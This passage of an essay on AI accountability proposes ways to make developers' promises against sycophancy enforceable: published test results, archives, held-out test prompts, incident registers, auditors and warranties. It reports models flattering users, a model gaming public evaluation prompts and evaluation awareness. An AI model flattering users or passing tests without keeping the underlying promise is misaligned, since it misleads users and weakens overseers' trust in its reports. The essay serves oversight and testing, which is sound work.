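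McMullan and Frazier also say that governments can probably require developers to publish their specifications, regulate conduct, and refuse to buy models that don't suit them, all without dictating values. The last power carries a risk because a developer may find it cheaper to train one model for everyone than a separate one for the government, so the government's preferences could affect all users. An agency that can cancel a contract over untruthful answers could also cancel one over answers it merely dislikes. For flattery, the agency could reduce this risk by testing whether the model gives hopeful and worried officials the same facts about the bridge, which doesn't require anyone in government to decide what the right answer is.

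## How outside observers could make the promises bind

Customers, courts and regulators can punish a developer for flattery only if someone shows that its models flatter more than it promised. Developers hold most of the evidence and decide how much to publish. Chan proposes that they publish far more, and outsiders can also collect some themselves.

### What Chan asks developers to publish

Chan wants evidence of how models behave and of how their developers try to produce that behaviour. Each system card would give a test result for every behaviour in the specification or explain why there isn't one. The results would be as detailed as the rules. For example, OpenAI divides "Be honest and transparent" into smaller rules such as "Do not lie" and "Express uncertainty", so a single score for honesty wouldn't be enough.

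Under this system, OpenAI would have had to either cover sycophancy in the GPT-6 Astra card or explain why it didn't. The company may already have a figure to publish, since Guo and Wolfe mention that it has other tests that examine particular issues in much finer detail than their 596 prompts.

Developers would keep measuring after release, while protecting users' privacy, and publish the results in regular reports or on a live dashboard. They would also describe every significant breach, including how serious it was, how they investigated it and what they changed afterwards. Chan suggests linking each rule in the specification to breaches of that rule. Someone reading "Don't be sycophantic" could then go to OpenAI's account of its April 2025 breach.

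Developers would also describe their internal processes, such as how often they test for adherence, which employee is responsible for it and whether staff can report serious violations. For flattery, the most useful disclosure might be which measurements could lead a developer to withdraw a model. If OpenAI had already published the sycophancy score at which it would block a launch, its managers would have found it harder to overrule their testers' doubts about HH.

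Chan cites xAI as an example of why processes matter. In July 2025 an unauthorised change to the system prompt led Grok to make frequent antisemitic comments. The 20 August version of xAI's risk framework described no measures to prevent such changes. Chan suggests that developers could eventually use hardware-signed attestation, in which the computer running the model produces cryptographic proof that the system prompt in use matches the published one.

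Chan argues that this could start a race to the top. A developer that shows it keeps its promises would attract buyers in fields such as health care and government, and its rivals would have to match it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for managing the risks of more capable models, probably led other developers to publish similar plans. Publishing also helps developers coordinate, because one may accept the burden of something like attestation only if it knows others are trying to do the same.

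The precedent supports only part of the argument. It shows that developers copy one another's documents, but they may do so without behaving any better. A race to the top also needs buyers who prefer the better product, so it could benefit hospitals but leave the café owner with the same flattering assistant.

Chan also concedes that outsiders may be unable to verify what a developer reports, that the most important processes may be too commercially sensitive to publish, and that a low score may mean a behaviour is hard to train, not that the developer made little effort. Chan even doubts whether the difference between 95% and 98% adherence means much. A model with 95% adherence breaks the rule two and a half times as often as one with 98%, which could matter a lot for flattery, but only if both models faced the same prompts.

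### What outsiders can do without permission

An archive of every version of a developer's documents is the easiest tool to build. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' policies, stores each version with a date and a hash, a short string computed from the text that changes if even one character does. If a company later disputes what it published, anyone with a copy can recompute the hash and compare it with the stored one. A match shows that nobody has altered the copy since the archive published the hash, but not that the archive copied the page correctly. A second, independent archive would help check that.

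Software can find every change to a company's web pages, but a person still has to work out which changes matter. On 5 September 2026 ConductAtlas recorded that several documents, including the system card for o3 and o4-mini, had disappeared from the list on OpenAI's safety page. A "Load more" button had appeared at the bottom of the list, so OpenAI had probably just shortened what the page displays. ConductAtlas rated the change as low severity.

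Archives are most useful for documents when the developer doesn't keep the old versions. OpenAI already keeps dated copies of the Model Spec, but a promise in a blog post or on a help page is easier to lose.

To find out whether behaviour has changed, outsiders need the same group to put the same set of prompts to every new model. Existing audits come close, and the one by Moore and colleagues detected the rise in sycophancy with GPT-4o. But these were research projects, and researchers get little credit for repeating an old test on a new model. An outside group could take over Model Spec Evals, run it on each new model and add more prompts about flattery.

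The group should publish some of its prompts and keep the rest secret. Critics could check whether the public prompts are fair, and the group could compare results on the two sets to detect whether a developer had trained its model on the public ones. If a model flatters on 2% of the public prompts and 9% of comparable secret ones, the developer probably did. The secret prompts won't stay secret, however, because every prompt sent to a proprietary model passes through the developer's servers. The group could replace a quarter of them at each release and run the previous model on the new ones to keep the results comparable.

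A panel can find only the kinds of flattery that its designers thought of. Users find others, as they did when they posted HH's replies in April 2025, and a public register could keep such reports together. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, gathers reports of harm from AI systems, many of them from the news. That approach suits deaths and lawsuits better than less serious cases, such as a model praising a café budget that omits the rent. A register of broken promises would need the full conversation, the date, the model and the clause that the reply seems to break. A volunteer could then send the same messages to the model 50 times to see whether the reply was a fluke.

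The number of reports would be a poor measure of how often a model flatters. A popular assistant will attract more complaints than an obscure one, and some people will provoke bad replies on purpose. People who enjoy being flattered won't complain, though a friend or business partner who has seen what the assistant said may report it. The register would mainly supply new cases for the panel to test.

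Scorecards put the evidence in a form that busy buyers can use. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index, and Wang and colleagues graded 16 developers on their promises to the White House. A scorecard on flattery should give separate marks for what a developer promises and how its models behave, because a developer that had promised nothing could get a perfect score if the only mark were for promises kept.

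### What needs the developer's help

Only developers can measure flattery across real conversations. An outside group could write the scoring program, have the developer run it on a random sample of conversations, and receive only the totals, so that nobody outside the company reads users' messages. A sample of 10,000 conversations would be enough to measure a 5% rate of flattery to within about 0.4 percentage points. The sample would include users with months of saved memories, whom outside testers rarely reach, and would largely avoid evaluation awareness. Someone would still have to check that the developer had drawn the sample at random.

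Outsiders cannot tell from any sample of conversations whether a developer has kept a promise about its motives, such as OpenAI's on system messages in ChatGPT. They need internal records or an employee willing to talk. Some employees talked to the New York Times about GPT-4o. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the newspaper also reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before a hacking incident.

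Few employees would risk talking to a reporter to raise a doubt about a chatbot's tone. Raising one would be easier if developers said whether and when staff can report serious violations, as Chan suggests. Reports should go to someone who didn't approve the launch, such as a board member or an outside auditor.

### Whether the White House Accord's auditors will look for flattery

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. They first committed to this in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement signed with President Trump on 29 September. Each company is to set up internal controls on its most advanced models, have an internal team check them and an external auditor assess whether they work, and appoint a committee of independent directors to oversee all of this (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI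 Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

These auditors probably won't examine flattery. The controls are meant to cover a model's "alignment", which could include sycophancy if a company reads the word broadly. But the risks listed in the Accord are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems. In its December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House refers to alignment "around critical areas" and again mentions models getting into systems unexpectedly. An auditor who assesses a company's controls also won't assess flattery if the company has no control for it.

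Even if an auditor did look, customers might not learn the result, because the auditor reports to the company's board. They might also wait a long time, because the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The companies have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum standards for their controls, so an auditor hired in December may at first have no agreed standard to check against.

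Duball reports that the White House announced no way of enforcing the Accord, which Trump called "morally binding". Trump left the FTC out when he named several agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, but the FTC's chairman helps lead the task force that oversees the Accord (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). If a company falsely advertised that an independent auditor had approved its model, the FTC could treat the claim like any other misleading statement.

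It is also unclear who counts as an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord sets no qualifications or rules on conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that a favourable report means little. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter requirements, but the Accord does leave these gaps. The choice of auditor is also politically contentious. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement long concerned with AI risks.

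A company could still ask these auditors to verify one published figure on flattery, such as Anthropic's sycophancy rate for guidance conversations. An auditor with access to the private data could repeat the calculation on a fresh sample and publish a one-page result.

### Staking money on the result

A published test result hurts a developer only if customers care about it. A warranty imposes a cost directly, because the developer promises to pay if its model fails. Any developer can publish "Don't be sycophantic" at no cost, but a warranty would be expensive for a developer with a flattering model, which would expect to pay repeatedly. A developer with a candid model would rarely have to pay, so offering a warranty is evidence that the model is candid.

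Large customers could write similar terms into their contracts. A hospital could insist on a lower fee if the model fails an agreed test, and on the right to cancel without penalty if it fails twice. The lower fee should depend on the test, not on proof of harm. The hospital would struggle to show that a doctor missed a diagnosis because the assistant had agreed with her too readily, and a dispute over one case could last for years.

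Chan leaves open how insurance should interact with evidence of adherence. An insurer that pays when a model fails has good reason to test the model itself, and can charge careless developers more. But insurance also shifts the loss away from the developer that caused it. If a failure costs £10 million in refunds and the insurer pays £9 million, the developer pays only £1 million until its premium rises. The policy would need to leave the developer with a large share of the loss.

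Regular testing would help insurers set those premiums. Desai describes a new service from AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). It combines an established kind of security audit with a certificate for AI agents, and the agents are due for retesting every quarter. A certificate like this could include a test of flattery if buyers asked for one.

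### Turning one clause into an enforceable promise

OpenAI's rule that the facts in an answer shouldn't depend on the user's phrasing is a good place to start, because an outsider can test it without deciding how much praise a poem deserves. The table shows one way to turn the rule into an enforceable promise, using illustrative numbers.

| Part of the promise | Proposed term |
|---|---|
| Metric | Average "swing" between hopeful and worried versions of 500 yes-or-no questions |
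| Threshold | The developer promises a swing of at most 5 percentage points, and the tester declares a breach above 7.5 |
| Tester | A university group that the developer neither chooses nor pays |
| Publication date | Two weeks after each release, then every three months |
| Consequence | A notice beside the clause, a 5% refund to business customers for that quarter, and their right to cancel |

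In each question, "yes" is the answer the hopeful user wants. The tester asks every question ten times in a hopeful version and ten times in a worried one. If the assistant tells the hopeful café owner that she will break even in six of ten attempts, and the worried one in two of ten, the swing on that question is 40 points. For question i, let Hᵢ be the share of "yes" answers to the hopeful version and Wᵢ the share to the worried one. The overall score is

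S = average of (Hᵢ − Wᵢ) over all 500 questions

A model that ignores phrasing scores about zero, and one that contradicts everybody gets a negative score. The questions have to be hard enough that phrasing could change a model's answer. Few models will give a different boiling point for water because someone sounds hopeful, so nearly every developer would pass a test made of 500 such questions.

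The gap between 5 and 7.5 allows for chance. If a model's true swing typically varies by 15 points from one question to another, the margin of error on S is about 2.4 points. A model exactly at the promised limit would then fail about 2% of the time by chance, and the tester would catch a model with a true swing of 10 points about 98% of the time. The tester should also report results by subject, since a model may be steady on engineering questions but not on questions about marriage. With only 100 questions on a subject, the margin of error exceeds 5 points, so the tester should run more tests before calling a bad result a breach.

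A model could also score zero by replying "it depends" to everything. The promise therefore needs a second condition, such as giving a definite answer to at least 90% of the questions that the supplied information can settle.

The repeat tests matter because developers change models after release. A test run only when GPT-4o first appeared would have missed HH. A quarterly test could have missed it too, so the developer should also notify the tester of every update.

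The penalty can be smaller if testing is reliable. Suppose, in the honesty condition, that flattery earns a developer 5 and that exposure costs it only 2 in future profit, because many of its customers like being flattered. If outsiders expose one breach in ten, the penalty must be at least 48 to make honesty more profitable than flattery. If they expose 98%, a penalty of about 3.1 is enough. Whether a 5% refund is that large depends on how much the developer earns from businesses, so it would have to disclose some sales information before anyone could set the figure properly.

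### Objections to the design

A developer could train its model to pass the consistency test. For this clause that would be partly welcome, since a model that learns to give hopeful and worried users the same facts has learned to keep the promise. But the model might learn to ignore "I'm confident I will" and still change its answer when a user says how many evenings she spent on the budget. To guard against this, the tester can write new phrasings for each round, and the developer can reword real questions from its users and report the swing on those too. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko describes a more general problem with independent auditing, which is that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A consistency test should stay useful longer than most, because the tester doesn't need to know more than the model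 to notice that it has changed its answer.

The developer could also keep the model's facts consistent but let it flatter people in other ways, perhaps by calling the café owner's budget brilliant just before mentioning the rent. The clause permits this, and the owner would at least hear about the rent. Other clauses would need other tests.

Chan's concern about vaguer specifications is harder to answer, since nobody can make a developer promise anything. The design reduces the temptation to be vague by separating a few measurable promises from the rest of the document. Anthropic could leave its constitution as it is and publish the swing promise on a separate page. It could also commit to a fixed term, such as two years, so that it couldn't withdraw the promise after a bad result. Archives would show when a developer let a promise lapse. Any further pressure has to come from buyers who refuse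 to sign without the promise, and if too few of them care, developers will probably stick to general statements.

Cost is a weaker objection. At three cents an answer, the test's 10,000 answers would cost $300. Writing good questions and checking the scoring would cost much more, because they take skilled people months. Desai warns that expensive assurance could shut out smaller developers. Here the outside group would pay for the test, so a small developer could take it for free, though it might not be able to afford the warranty. The group would need a steady income from foundations or from the hospitals and agencies that use its results, and each of them would be tempted to let the others pay.

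The objection about auditors applies to the tools that need a developer's consent. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, so the auditor has the same difficulty with the developer that Ruth has with her clients. Companies also pay the auditors who check their accounts, but according to a notice from the SEC, the US securities regulator, those auditors must follow standards set by a separate body, the PCAOB. AI auditors have no equivalent under the Accord. Desai proposes that they disclose their commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria and submit to independent review of their work.

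Developers could go further by paying into a common fund that assigns auditors at random, so that auditors would have no client to please. Until such a fund exists, the outside panel offers a partial check. For example, if a paid auditor reports a swing of 3 points and a university group using its own questions finds a swing of 12 points, a hospital can ask both to publish their prompts before it renews its contract.
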